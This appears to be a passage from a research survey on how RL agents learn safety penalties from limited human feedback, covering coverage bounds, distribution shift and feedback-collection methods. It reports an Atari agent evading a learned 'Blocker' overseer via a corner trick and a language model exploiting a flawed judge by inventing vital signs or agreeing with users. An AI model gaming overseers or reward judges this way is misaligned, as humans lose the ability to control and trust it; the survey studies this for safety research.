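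So feedback does not need broad coverage if it covers the routes the agent will compare when it plans, including the harmful route it would otherwise take and the safe route it should take instead. Exploration around the primary policy provides labels from the harmful route and cells beside it. Demonstrations may cover the safe route thoroughly and still give the agent no reason to leave the harmful one.

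The maps don't prove that this is why exploration succeeded. An exploring agent receives the true penalty for each action, while an agent learning from demonstrations has to guess which actions were harmful, so the two differ in label quality as well as coverage. The explanation also fits the conservative strategy better than the radical one, which takes a random action nine times out of ten and might have been expected to wander further.

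Labels from irrelevant regions can even make an agent worse if its model is too simple to fit all of them. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, give an example in which a simulated robot has to steer to a target. The robot has a mass of 1 in one part of the world and 4 in another, so the best steering rule differs between them. The demonstrator's route stays in the first part, but the robot's early attempts stray into the second. When correct labels from there are added, the single linear rule the robot learns becomes a compromise between the two parts. The robot learned to match the demonstrator from demonstrations alone, but not from labels on its own attempts.

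In their other simulations, on 100 random 15 by 15 grids where 8% of cells carried a penalty, labels from states the robot had reached helped a simple linear classifier learn better than it did from demonstrations. Deep decision trees, which could represent the demonstrator's policy, learned equally well from either source. This held even when 30% of the labels were random, although both sources then required more data. Coverage mattered less once the model could copy the demonstrator accurately, as imitation learning theory predicts.

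### Would people's feedback give the same results?

The programs that supplied feedback in the blind-spot and side-effect experiments judged every action instantly and never got tired or changed their standards. Ramakrishnan and colleagues warn that people react more slowly, so an agent may attach a correction to the wrong action. They list tests with real users as future work. A later comparison by Anand and Saisubramanian also found that corrections needed little feedback and that action mismatch was less effective, but it used simulated feedback and recorded gameplay. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out that simulations can't show whether real users can turn a robot's request into useful guidance.

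The pilot study by Laskey and colleagues shows how people can change the result. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations by remote control, then continued the training in two ways, in varying order. In one, they gave 40 more demonstrations. In the other, they labelled 40 of the robot's own attempts by watching a video at half speed and marking what the robot should have done. The robot succeeded in about 60% of tests after training on demonstrations alone and about 40% after training that included labels.

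The labels covered states that the robot actually reached, which should in theory have helped, but people found the labels hard to give. When five of the students tried to reproduce their own remote-control commands in the labelling program, the correlation with the original commands was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for moving the arm in and out. The robot's mistakes also took it into states that required more complicated manoeuvres. Its average error on held-out data was 3.4 mm with the labels and 2.1 mm with demonstrations alone, though the held-out data for the labels included those harder states.

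The students labelled recordings and never saw what their suggested actions would have done, so the study did not test corrections as Saisubramanian and colleagues define them. The task also had no side effects. The study still shows that better coverage can fail to help if it comes with less reliable labels, a problem that a simulated oracle leaves out.

When people choose when to give feedback, their choice adds another source of bias, which may itself be informative. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares feedback requested by a robot system with feedback that people volunteered. People gave more feedback when asked, with an average volume of 9.22 compared with 5.24, and showed no clear increase in mental effort. The requested feedback was also more positive, averaging 0.93 compared with 0.78.

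But the volunteered feedback reflected people's sense of safety much better than the requested feedback did. The estimated difference was 1.0, with a 95% credible interval from 0.13 to 1.9, so its size is uncertain. A likely explanation is that people spoke up when something bothered them, while requests also collected approval from uneventful moments. If so, silence also carries some information, but experiments with a simulated oracle that answers every query can't show how an agent should interpret it.

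## What happens when the agent plans with a penalty that has gaps?

An agent that replans with a learned penalty may enter states with little or no feedback, where the penalty may be wrong. The penalty's errors on the new route tend to be worse than average, because an agent that minimises predicted harm favours routes whose harm it underestimates.

Suppose ten routes have the same length and each causes harm of 5. For each route, the agent is equally likely to predict 2 or 8, so its errors average zero. But there is a 99.9% chance that at least one prediction is 2, and the agent will then take a route whose harm it underestimates by 3.

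The problem is worst where data are scarce. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) gives an example with 1,000 actions, of which one succeeds 99% of the time and the others 1% of the time. Its probabilities correspond to about 10,000 trials of the good action and one trial of each bad one. At least one bad action then almost certainly has a perfect record and the good action almost certainly does not, so an agent that picks the action with the best record picks a bad one. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that agents that overestimate actions with little supporting data choose them confidently and fail when deployed.

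### Harm can move to a route without labels

Suppose the box-pushing robot has three routes to its goal. Its usual route crosses a rug, and feedback has taught it the correct penalty for doing so. Another route crosses a painted floor, which the box also damages. No feedback covers paint, and the robot's model happens to predict a penalty of 0 for it, which can result from how the surface is coded. The longest route does no damage.

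| Route | Task cost | True penalty | Predicted penalty at first | Predicted penalty after feedback on paint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rug | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Paint | 12 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Clean | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a slack of 4, the robot may take any of the three routes. It predicts no harm on the painted route or the clean one, and Saisubramanian and colleagues break such ties by choosing the route that is better for the task, so it takes the painted route. The robot does as much harm as before and spends 2 more units on the task.

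If a person watches the new route and reports the damage to the paint, the agent corrects its prediction. With a slack of 4, it then takes the clean route and does no harm. With a slack of 2, the clean route is too long. The rug and paint routes now tie at 10, so the agent goes back to the rug. The extra feedback has saved 2 units of task cost but hasn't reduced the harm.

The agent can also underestimate how much slack it needs to avoid all harm, because it calculates this from the predicted penalties. Its first predictions would give 12 − 10 = 2, which rules out the clean route. It would get the right answer, 14 − 10 = 4, only after the feedback on paint.

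The extra feedback has to come from the new route, because corrections along the primary policy would mostly produce more labels for the rug. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) describes a method that collects feedback as the policy changes. It first trains a cost model on existing preference data. While the agent is learning its policy, people label a small number of its new trajectories, and the method uses these labels to update the cost model.

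One more round may not be enough. If five unlabelled surfaces were all harmful and each offered a route that scored better than the clean one, the robot could damage all five before it tried the clean route.

### False alarms can cause detours and even harm

Now suppose the painted floor is harmless but the model predicts a penalty of 10 for it. With a slack of 4, the robot takes the clean route at a cost of 14, although the painted route is just as harmless and costs only 12.

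With a slack of 2, the false alarm causes harm. The clean route is too long, and the robot predicts a penalty of 10 for both of the others, so it takes the shorter one and dirties the rug. It could have avoided this by taking the painted route, which is 2 units longer.

Demonstrations and corrections can easily produce such false alarms. If the person always takes the clean route, an agent that assumes every other action is harmful will penalise the painted route too.

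False alarms are also harder to correct than missed harms, because the robot avoids places whose harm it overestimates, and its own runs therefore produce no labels there. When it underestimates the harm, it enters the place, and a person who is watching can report the damage. In the example, the false penalty for paint could remain however much more feedback people give on the rug and the clean floor.

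A tiny false penalty can cause a long detour. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that their method will use all the slack for a minimal reduction in harm. If the model predicted a penalty of 0.1 on a harmless route costing 10 and 0 on a route costing 14, the robot would take the longer route. An agent that added cost and penalty would compare 10.1 with 14 and take the shorter one. But adding them wouldn't have prevented the original mistake about paint, because the totals for rug, paint and clean floor would have been 20, 12 and 14.

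Saisubramanian and colleagues varied the slack from 40% to 100% of the calculated value, using penalties learned from 7,000 queries or 100 exploration runs. As the slack increased, average harm tended to fall, while the cost of the task changed little. Their experiments used small worlds with few combinations of features, so the agent probably had accurate penalties for most of the routes that the extra slack allowed. In the three-route example, by contrast, increasing the slack from 2 to 4 makes no difference until somebody labels the paint.

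### How wrong can the predicted harm be?

The error in the predicted harm of a policy has an upper limit that depends on the coverage of the feedback. Let R_N(s, a) be the true penalty, R̂_N(s, a) the learned one and e(s, a) = R̂_N(s, a) − R_N(s, a) the error. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later harm, so that harm after t steps counts γᵗ times as much as immediate harm. For a policy π, the true and predicted totals are

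H(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R_N(sₜ, aₜ)] and Ĥ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R̂_N(sₜ, aₜ)],

where E is the average over the runs that π produces. The derivation assumes that the agent's model of where its actions lead is correct.

1. Subtracting the totals gives Ĥ(π) − H(π) = E[Σ γᵗ e(sₜ, aₜ)].
2. Let d_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) be the discounted visitation distribution, in which the factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. The difference is then Σ d_π(s, a) e(s, a) / (1 − γ), summed over all states and actions.
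3. Replacing each error by its absolute value can only increase the sum, so |Ĥ(π) − H(π)| ≤ Σ d_π(s, a) |e(s, a)| / (1 − γ).
4. By the definition of the coverage ratio C, d_π(s, a) is never more than C × d_data(s, a). If ε is the average absolute error on the feedback distribution, then

|Ĥ(π) − H(π)| ≤ Cε/(1 − γ).

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) applies the same two ideas to the more general problem of estimating a policy's value from recorded data. These ideas are an exact formula for the error under the new policy and a translation between distributions. The paper's final bound uses squared errors, so the ratio C appears as √C.

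The earlier move with a coverage ratio of 40 makes up 4% of the later policy's discounted steps and 0.1% of the feedback. If the learned penalty is wrong by 10 for that move and correct everywhere else, the average error on the feedback is only 0.01. With C = 40 and γ = 0.95, the bound is 40 × 0.01/0.05 = 8. The actual error is 0.04 × 10/0.05, which is also 8, so the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions.

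If the later policy reaches a state and action that the feedback never includes, C is infinite and the bound places no limit on the error. The painted floor is such a case. The model's error there does not contribute to ε, so ε can be 0 while the prediction for the painted route is wrong by 10. Step 4 requires a finite C, so we cannot treat the product of an infinite C and an ε of 0 as 0.

Assumptions about features can restore a guarantee. Jiang and Xie show that for models linear in the features, the feedback only has to cover the combinations of features that matter under the new policy. But if paint has its own feature, labels from rugs still give no information about paint.

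The feedback doesn't have to include whole routes either. Jiang and Xie contrast their bound with an older method that reweights complete trajectories. If the data come from an agent that chooses between two actions at random, that method gives a single sequence of 20 actions a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million. If every action leads back to the same state, the coverage ratio in their bound is only 2.

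### From wrong predictions to avoidable harm

A bound on the prediction error also limits the avoidable harm. Let π̂ be the policy the agent chooses and π* the least harmful policy that the slack allows. The agent picked π̂ because its predicted harm is no higher than that of π*, so

H(π̂) − H(π*) ≤ [H(π̂) − Ĥ(π̂)] + [Ĥ(π*) − H(π*)].

The left-hand bracket is how far the agent underestimates the harm of the policy it chose, and the right-hand bracket is how far it overestimates the harm of the best policy. When the robot wrongly takes the painted route with a slack of 4, the brackets are 10 and 0. When a false alarm about paint makes it cross the rug with a slack of 2, they are 0 and 10. Each bracket is at most Cε/(1 − γ), where C is calculated for that bracket's policy. The bound is therefore a formal reason to cover both the route the agent will choose and the one it should choose.

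*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a theorem by Rashidinejad and colleagues about agents that learn only from recorded data. If the best policy's coverage ratio is infinite, meaning the data does not cover that policy, no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the policy that collected the data. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) cites a theorem by Zhu and colleagues that an agent may fail if it simply maximises a reward fitted to data from a suboptimal policy.

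### Why a low average error is not enough

If the feedback includes every state and action at least occasionally, a low enough average error guarantees little avoidable harm, but the required error can be very small. Suppose a map has 900 state-action pairs and the feedback covers them equally, so no policy can have a coverage ratio above 900. With γ = 0.95, the two brackets add up to at most 36,000ε. Guaranteeing avoidable harm below 1 would then require an average error below about 0.00003, on penalties that go up to 10.

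If the target for ε is fixed first, the guarantee disappears. For example, an average error of 0.001 allows the penalty to be wrong by 10 on a surface that makes up one in 10,000 labels. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret, the loss compared with the best policy. But they also prove that for any fixed error, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret. They find similar problems when training discourages the agent from departing far from a reference policy.

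A better learning method cannot remove the dependence on coverage. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that for every learner there is some true reward that forces regret of order

√(Cε) + R_max √(C log|F|/N),

with a probability that does not shrink to zero. Here ε is the average squared error that remains because the candidate models cannot fully represent the truth, F is the set of candidates, N is the number of examples and R_max limits the noise in the labels. More examples reduce only the term containing N. The other term would remain if, for instance, the robot's state left out the surface type.

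A learned penalty can also rank policies in the wrong order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems by Skalse and colleagues, who call a pair of reward functions "hackable" if one ranks policy A above policy B while the other ranks B above A. Both theorems assume finite numbers of states and actions.

- If the available policies include a continuous range (formally, an open set), two reward functions that each distinguish between some policies can avoid all such reversals only by ranking every policy in the same order.
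- If there is only a finite list of policies, some reward function with a different ranking always avoids reversals. The 2026 paper adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.

In the three-route example, the true penalty ranks rug and paint equally, and the first prediction ranks paint and clean floor equally, so they never rank two routes in opposite orders. But suppose the robot can also choose randomly between the rug and clean routes, taking each half the time. This policy has an average penalty of 5 under both the true penalty and the prediction. The painted route has a true penalty of 10 and a predicted penalty of 0, so the random policy is better than paint under the true penalty but worse under the prediction.

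These theorems are about the order of policies and don't measure how much harm results. Reversing two policies doesn't matter if the agent would never choose either. And even when the robot has only the three fixed routes, no two of which are reversed, it does the full harm of 10 because it breaks the tie between paint and clean floor by cost.

### When the agent gets past a learned overseer

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested what happens when an agent keeps learning under a model of human judgement. In three Atari games, one of the researchers watched the agent learn for about four and a half hours and replaced any action that would have led to a "catastrophe". The team then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these interventions and used it to oversee the agent for another 12 to 24 hours. The agent also received a negative reward whenever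 it tried a blocked action. The researchers accepted some false alarms when they set the Blocker's cutoff, to avoid missing catastrophes.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The character dies on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight |

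An agent without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Blocker trained for Pong also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. A learned model can therefore still work when the states an agent visits change. In Pong, the danger depended only on the paddle's position, and a small network could learn this from 120 examples.

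Road Runner was harder. Dying at the right moment lets the agent repeat part of Level 1, where it earns more points than on Level 2. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The death rate rose almost as high as it was without oversight. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the Blocker failed because this position looks unlike the others, and they compare the agent's exploration to a random search for inputs that the Blocker misclassifies.

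Wrong labels also contributed to the deaths. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. They do not report adding new frames, so missing states were probably not the whole cause. They attribute the remaining deaths to a training set too small to cover the variety of ways to die.

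The person stopped overseeing the agent once the Blocker did well on held-out examples from the oversight period. The agent had not yet discovered the trick in the corner, so this test could not have revealed it. Saunders and colleagues recognise that the states the agent visits change as it learns, and they suggest bringing the person back for further periods of oversight.

New examples of danger take longer to collect as the agent gets safer. In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds to check each observation and had to check 166 for each catastrophic one, so collecting 120 catastrophic examples took about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic, so collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days.

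Even an accurate penalty did not keep the agent safe on its own. In a comparison condition without the Blocker, the agent received large negative rewards for catastrophes but never stopped causing them. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced this to forgetting. As the agent avoided the danger, it had fewer experiences to remind it of the penalty. After it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

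### Recent measurements of harm after training

*Trial without Error* changed the agent's behaviour but kept the same game. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) changed the surroundings, adding a new danger zone to a navigation task after the agent had learned a constraint. The agent's violation rate rose from 0.83 to 1.52, while the rate for an agent without a constraint rose from 1.76 to 2.59.

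The learned constraint still helped overall, but the increase was similar with it (0.69) and without it (0.83), so it seems to have offered little protection from the new zone. Results varied widely over the ten trials, and the difference could be due to chance. A version built on a small language model had no violations before or after the change, but it succeeded in only about 20% of cases.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) compares ways of changing a robot's policy in response to limited human feedback on safety. The researchers ran each modified policy 500 times at each setting. Setting a stricter target did not significantly reduce the error rate for the alternatives to their own method. They think the likely reason is a shift in which states the robot visited and which actions it chose.

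The clearest recent measurements come from language models, where outputs take the place of states and actions. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write notes on conversations between doctors and patients. A second language model, the judge, scored the notes for completeness but overrated those with invented vital signs. Before training, 1.6% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs.

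The researchers used eight labelled notes to revise the judge's instructions, then trained the writing model against the revised judge. When the eight notes came from the model's usual output, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose to 19.8%, and quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they came from a distribution that gave more weight to what an optimised model might write, the share fell to 1.0% and quality was 0.658. Another language model judged the quality, so these scores may not match a physician's opinion.

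Dandapanthula and colleagues explain how a judge can be accurate on typical outputs and still be dangerous to optimise against. They assume that training multiplies the probability of each output by e^(β × score), where β is the strength of optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose 3% of outputs are bad, and the judge mistakenly gives them a score of 1, while all other outputs get a score of 0. Training would then raise the share of bad outputs from 3% to 19% at β = 2, 63% at β = 4 and 99% at β = 8.

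They also prove that the loss from training is at most β/2 times a coverage factor times the variance of the judge's error on the labelled distribution. The coverage factor plays the same role as C for the robot. It covers the model trained against the revised judge, the model that would have been trained against the true reward, and all the models in between.

In a second experiment, the researchers calculated the result of training exactly, which isolates the effect of where the labels come from. A model answered factual questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Optimising against the judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Replacing the judge's scores with true ones on 256 answers drawn from the model's usual output still left the error rate above 33%, because 97% of those answers were already correct.

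## Can better collection of feedback fill the gaps?

Labels from an agent's old behaviour can be nearly useless for its new behaviour, so researchers have looked for better ways to collect feedback. In some methods, people label the agent's behaviour as it changes. In others, the agent chooses its questions, invents situations to ask about, or learns from recordings of things going wrong. Each has improved results in simulated tests, but each also needs something ordinary demonstrations do not, such as constant supervision, some real harm during training, or a model that can generate realistic situations.

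### Labelling the agent's new behaviour

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", for imitation learning. It works in rounds, collecting the expert's actions in states that the agent itself reaches.

1. The agent performs the task. At each step the expert takes control with probability β, which starts high and falls towards 0 in later rounds.
2. The expert states what they would have done in every state that the run reached.
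3. These labels join all the labels from earlier rounds.
4. The agent trains a new policy on the whole collection, and the next round begins.

*Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) points out that most reinforcement learning fits a policy only to new data, whereas DAgger trains it to do well on the data from every run so far. Keeping the old labels helps prevent the kind of forgetting that Saunders and colleagues saw in Pong.

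DAgger's guarantee depends on an argument about averages, which is simplest when the expert no longer takes control (β = 0). Let πᵢ be the agent's policy in round i, and let ℓᵢ(π) be the rate at which a policy π disagrees with the expert in the states the agent visits in that round.

1. The training method must be "no-regret", which means that over N rounds (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) ≤ ε_N + γ_N. Here ε_N is the lowest average rate that any single policy could have achieved on all the collected states, and γ_N shrinks towards 0 as N grows.
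2. At least one of the N policies does no worse than the average. In the states it visits itself, it disagrees with the expert at a rate of at most ε_N + γ_N.
3. If one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, this policy costs at most uT(ε_N + γ_N) more than the expert over T steps.

With T = 100, u = 1 and both error terms at 0.01, the extra cost is at most 2. The bound for behaviour cloning with a 1% error rate was 100.

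The guarantee is weak if one wrong action can ruin the run, because u is then large, or if no single policy fits labels from so many different states, because ε_N is then large. Laskey and colleagues found the second problem with a simulated robot whose mass changed in one part of its world. Ross and colleagues report that DAgger did better than earlier methods in two games. It learned to steer a car in Super Tux Kart from a person's labels, and to play Super Mario Bros. from the labels of a near-optimal planning program.

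However, the guarantee covers only the final policy and does not limit the harm done during training. In the later rounds the agent is in control, and the expert only records what they would have done. A box-pushing robot trained this way would have to push its box over the painted floor before anyone could label the result.

### Corrections that come too early

Letting a person take over at any moment makes collecting feedback safer, but it also removes the labels the agent most needs. If the person always takes over when the agent is three cells from a danger, the agent gets no labels from closer cells, however long the person watches. The Catcher agent that started near bad fruit did badly because its feedback had this gap.

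Ramakrishnan and colleagues fill the gap by predicting where the agent would have gone if nobody had stopped it.

1. The agent collects corrections in the usual way, with the oracle steering it away from danger.
2. From these runs it estimates a transition model, which gives the probability of each next observation after a given observation and action.
3. Whenever the oracle rejected an action, the program uses the model to predict the next few observations and marks them as unacceptable too.
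4. The blind-spot model trains on the original and the added labels together.

In Catcher, the agent then earned about as much reward as one that had collected its labels without anyone redirecting it, and it never had to approach bad fruit. Extending the labels also brought the agent's reward in Flappy Bird closer to the best possible.

The transition model has to predict what happens in places the oracle keeps the agent out of. This is fairly easy in Catcher because good and bad fruit look the same to the agent, so runs where the paddle moves closer to good fruit can also be used to predict what happens with bad fruit. A danger that changes how the agent moves, such as a patch of ice, would be harder to predict from corrected runs. If real data are scarce, Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest using the simulator's transitions instead, but these could be wrong for the same reason the agent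 has blind spots.

Extending the labels too far creates false alarms. Suppose a person stops the box-pushing robot at the edge of a rug three cells wide, with bare floor beyond it. Marking the next three cells as harmful covers the rug, but marking the next five also mislabels two cells of bare floor. A penalty model that uses only the surface type would then predict harm on bare floor throughout the room. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest a label that decays with distance. If each step kept 80% of the previous strength, the third cell would get 0.51 and the fifth 0.33. They accept some overprediction because it makes the agent slightly more cautious.

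If a slow person's correction became attached to the wrong action, the procedure would copy that mistake to several more states.

Corrections can also repair an existing set of demonstrations. In Catcher, the researchers started with 250 labels from demonstrations and added increasing numbers of labels from a monitoring session. The added labels considerably improved predictions for observations with feedback, and the agent earned much more reward than from demonstrations alone. Adding corrections to 1,000 demonstration labels in Flappy Bird brought a similar benefit.

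### Showing people only the unfamiliar runs

Labelling every run takes a lot of work, and most of the labels repeat information the agent already has. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) reduces the work by showing the evaluator only unfamiliar runs. The agent alternates between acting under its current policy and updating both its cost function and its policy. After each round, the program counts the "novel" states in each run, meaning states unlike any in the feedback so far. The evaluator sees a run only if it contains at least e such states.

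In a continuous world, almost every state is new if the program compares exact values. The program therefore gives each state a code of n bits, each recording which side of a random plane the state lies on, and treats states with the same code as the same. Two states whose directions differ by 10 degrees share a code with probability (1 − 10/180)ⁿ, which is 56% for 10 bits and 6% for 50. The program can mistake a new danger for something familiar if the code has too few bits, and it treats nearly every run as new if the code has too many.

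Counting states has an advantage over measuring a model's uncertainty, because the trees in a random forest can all make the same wrong prediction about painted floor. A novelty count could flag the paint at the first visit, provided the code distinguishes it from other surfaces. The number of queries also falls without a preset schedule, because runs contain fewer unfamiliar states as training continues.

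In a comparison on simulated feedback, the novelty rule gave the best results, using about 1,950 queries where the alternatives had a budget of 2,000. Choosing the runs on which the model was most uncertain worked better than choosing at random, and making more queries early worked better than spreading them evenly. The results are averages over only three training runs.

The complete method also did well on several safety tasks. In one, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and must stay out of a zone where it would earn more reward. The agent trained with the complete method broke this rule on none of its steps, while agents trained with two comparison methods broke it on 40% and 49% of theirs, even though those methods received feedback on every run.

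Chirra and colleagues also tested whether the learned costs would work for a different robot. They trained a cost function with a simple robot and gave it to a four-legged one, which learned the task from scratch without new feedback. In a task that confines the robot to a permitted area, the four-legged robot broke the rule on 0.18% of steps with the transferred cost function, compared with 0.63% when it learned from the true cost. It also earned less reward, 2.00 against 2.69. The cost function used only the sensors that detect goals, boundaries and obstacles, so it could be applied to either robot.

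Several gaps remain. A state stops being novel after one visit, whichever action the agent took there, so the agent may never get feedback on the other actions. Chirra and colleagues tried counting state-action pairs instead, but performance got worse. The evaluator can also miss a brief danger. If the threshold e is 5 and a dangerous region adds only three novel states to otherwise familiar runs, the evaluator never sees those runs. The agent also has to enter a region before it can get feedback on it, so the method reduces the labour of giving feedback more than the risk of collecting it.

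The evaluator can label a whole stretch of a run at once, marking it unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. The program then estimates the probability that a state is safe as the share of its appearances that fall in safe stretches. A harmless state that appears in 20 safe stretches and 30 unsafe ones gets 0.4, so the program treats it as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues prove that these errors are always on the side of caution, so a policy that meets the cost limit under the learned costs also meets it under the true ones. But the proof assumes that every state appears in the feedback. For tasks with small obstacles, the evaluator had to label single steps, which takes more work.

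### Choosing states and formats together

Anand and Saisubramanian have the agent choose both the states to ask about and the format of the question. Their agent has a list of all the states in its model, so it can select states far from its usual route. It groups states with similar features into clusters and spreads its questions across them.

1. In the first round, every cluster gets an equal share of the questions.
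2. After each round, the program measures how far the feedback departed from the model's earlier predictions in each cluster. The measure is D_KL(pᵗ ‖ qᵗ⁻¹), the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the feedback so far and the predictions before the latest round.
3. In the next round, each cluster gets questions in proportion to this figure, with a minimum of one.

Suppose a delivery robot has clusters for concrete, dry grass and wet grass, and asks people about 20 states in each round. Before the latest feedback, its model gave severe harm on wet grass a probability of 5%, but people then reported severe harm there. The divergence for wet grass is log(1/0.05), or about 3.0. For each of the other two surfaces, the model gave the right answer a probability of 90%, so the divergence is about 0.1. In the next round, the robot asks 18 questions about wet grass and one about each of the other surfaces.

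Asking about at least one state per cluster in each round keeps the agent from abandoning a cluster that looked safe at first, but it offers little protection if the cluster mixes safe and dangerous states. If 2% of the states in a cluster are dangerous and the agent asks about one per round, there is a 55% chance that it will find none of them in 30 rounds.

The agent then picks the feedback format f with the highest value of

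ψ(f) / (V_f C(f)) + √(log t / (n_f + ε)).

Here ψ(f) is the probability that the person will answer in format f, C(f) is the effort this takes them, t is the round, n_f is the number of times the agent has received feedback in that format, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The second term makes the agent more likely to try formats it has rarely used. V_f is the divergence between the feedback and the retrained model. The paper calls V_f information gain and describes the method as maximising it, but the printed formula divides by V_f and so favours formats whose feedback the model already reproduces well.

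The experiments cover seven formats: approval, correction, versions of both in which the person also says how severe the harm is, ranking, action mismatch and gaze. In the gaze format, the agent treats an action as acceptable if its outcome lies where the person was looking. The table describes the results for the individual formats and pairs of formats that the researchers discuss.

| Format | Alone | In combination |
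|---|---|---|
| Correction | Reduced harm with the least feedback, but needs constant supervision | Improved the results of approval and ranking |
| Action mismatch | Less effective | Better before corrections in box pushing, but after them in the vase task |
| Approval, with or without severity | Needed more feedback | Much better with corrections; the two kinds of approval together still needed many labels |
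| Ranking | Less effective | Better with corrections |

The best order for a pair of formats varied between tasks, and a designer would rarely know it beforehand, which is the main argument for letting the agent choose as it learns. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found a similar benefit from mixing two kinds of demonstration in Catcher. Their agent used a third of its budget on an optimal demonstrator, whose data made it cautious. It used the rest on a demonstrator who chose randomly among acceptable actions, which helped it tell safe states from blind spots. The agent did much better with this mix than with the random demonstrator alone.

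Anand and Saisubramanian tested their full method in four simulated tasks: crossing a city without damaging grass, reaching a goal without breaking vases, pushing a box that the robot can wrap to prevent harm, and playing the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road. The feedback came from a program in the first three tasks and from recordings of human play and gaze in Freeway. The method caused about as much harm as the best alternative, or less. The alternatives included always choosing the feedback format that took the least effort, always choosing the one people were most likely to answer, and asking about random states.

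Behaving more safely raised the agent's average cost to reach the goal. In the vase task, this cost was 63.0, compared with 36.0 for an agent that ignored side effects and 54.5 for one that knew the true penalties. In the city, the figures were 49.2, 36.1 and 51.4.

The city and vase tasks suit the method unusually well because each has only three valid combinations of the relevant features, so an agent using three clusters can ask about all of them in its first round. More clusters generally improved the results, which supports the idea that covering the feature combinations matters. But the designer had already told the agent which features to use. If the clusters grouped painted floor with bare floor, the agent could ask many questions about "floor" and learn little about paint. The experiments also assume that people answer accurately and immediately.

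### Asking about states nobody has visited

A program can show people an invented danger instead of waiting for the agent to encounter one. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) describe one such method, ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*.

1. The agent explores without a person, for example by acting at random, and a program trains a generative model on the record. The model gives a probability p(τ) for any trajectory τ, based on how likely its first state is and how likely each next state is after the action before it.
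2. The program searches for the trajectory with the highest value of J(τ) + λ log p(τ). J measures how useful a label on the trajectory would be, and λ sets how realistic the trajectory must be.
3. The person labels each step of the invented trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Four neural networks train on all the labels so far, and their average prediction becomes the reward model. The program then returns to the second step.

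Once the person is satisfied with the reward model, the agent uses it to plan in the real environment.

The program searches with four versions of J in turn:

- **Disagreement** among the four networks, which finds cases where a label is likely to change the model.
- **High predicted reward**, which finds behaviour that the model may wrongly rate as good.
- **Low predicted reward**, which produces more examples of unsafe states than the agent would normally meet.
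- **Novelty**, measured as distance from the trajectories already labelled.

The search for high predicted reward can find routes whose harm the agent underestimates while they are still imaginary.

In the clearest experiment, an agent moves around a square to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. It starts in the lower left corner in training, far from the trap, and in the upper right corner in the test, next to the trap. Two comparison methods collected feedback from the simulated user only on states that the agent had reached. Neither learned to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents failed in 75% of test runs. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state in the evaluation data, and its agent never entered the trap.

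The initial demonstrations led up and to the right towards the goal, so the early reward model predicted even higher rewards past the goal. The search for high predicted reward produced states in the upper right corner. The user labelled these neutral, which corrected the model before the agent had moved.

ReQueST also did better than the comparison methods in a car-racing game with images as input. Leaving out the search for low predicted reward hurt most there, because without it cars rarely left the road during training and the model saw few unsafe states. ReQueST needed fewer labels when it chose trajectories deliberately than when it drew them at random from the generative model.

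### Can the generator imagine what it has never seen?

The generative model is itself learned from sampled data, and the experiments give it more help than a real agent might have. In the trap task, Reddy and colleagues wrote the rules of movement by hand and set λ to 0, so the program could place the agent anywhere in the square, even where it could not have gone in one step. They describe the task as a sanity check and expected the method to fail if its questions had to be physically possible. The result shows that labels on the right states solve the problem, but not that a learned model would find those states.

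The test of ReQueST on handwritten digits has a similar weakness. The classifier started with labelled examples of the digits 5 to 9 and had to recognise 0 to 4. ReQueST generated images of the missing digits to be labelled, but its generative model had trained on images of all ten digits, so 0 to 4 were missing only from the labels.

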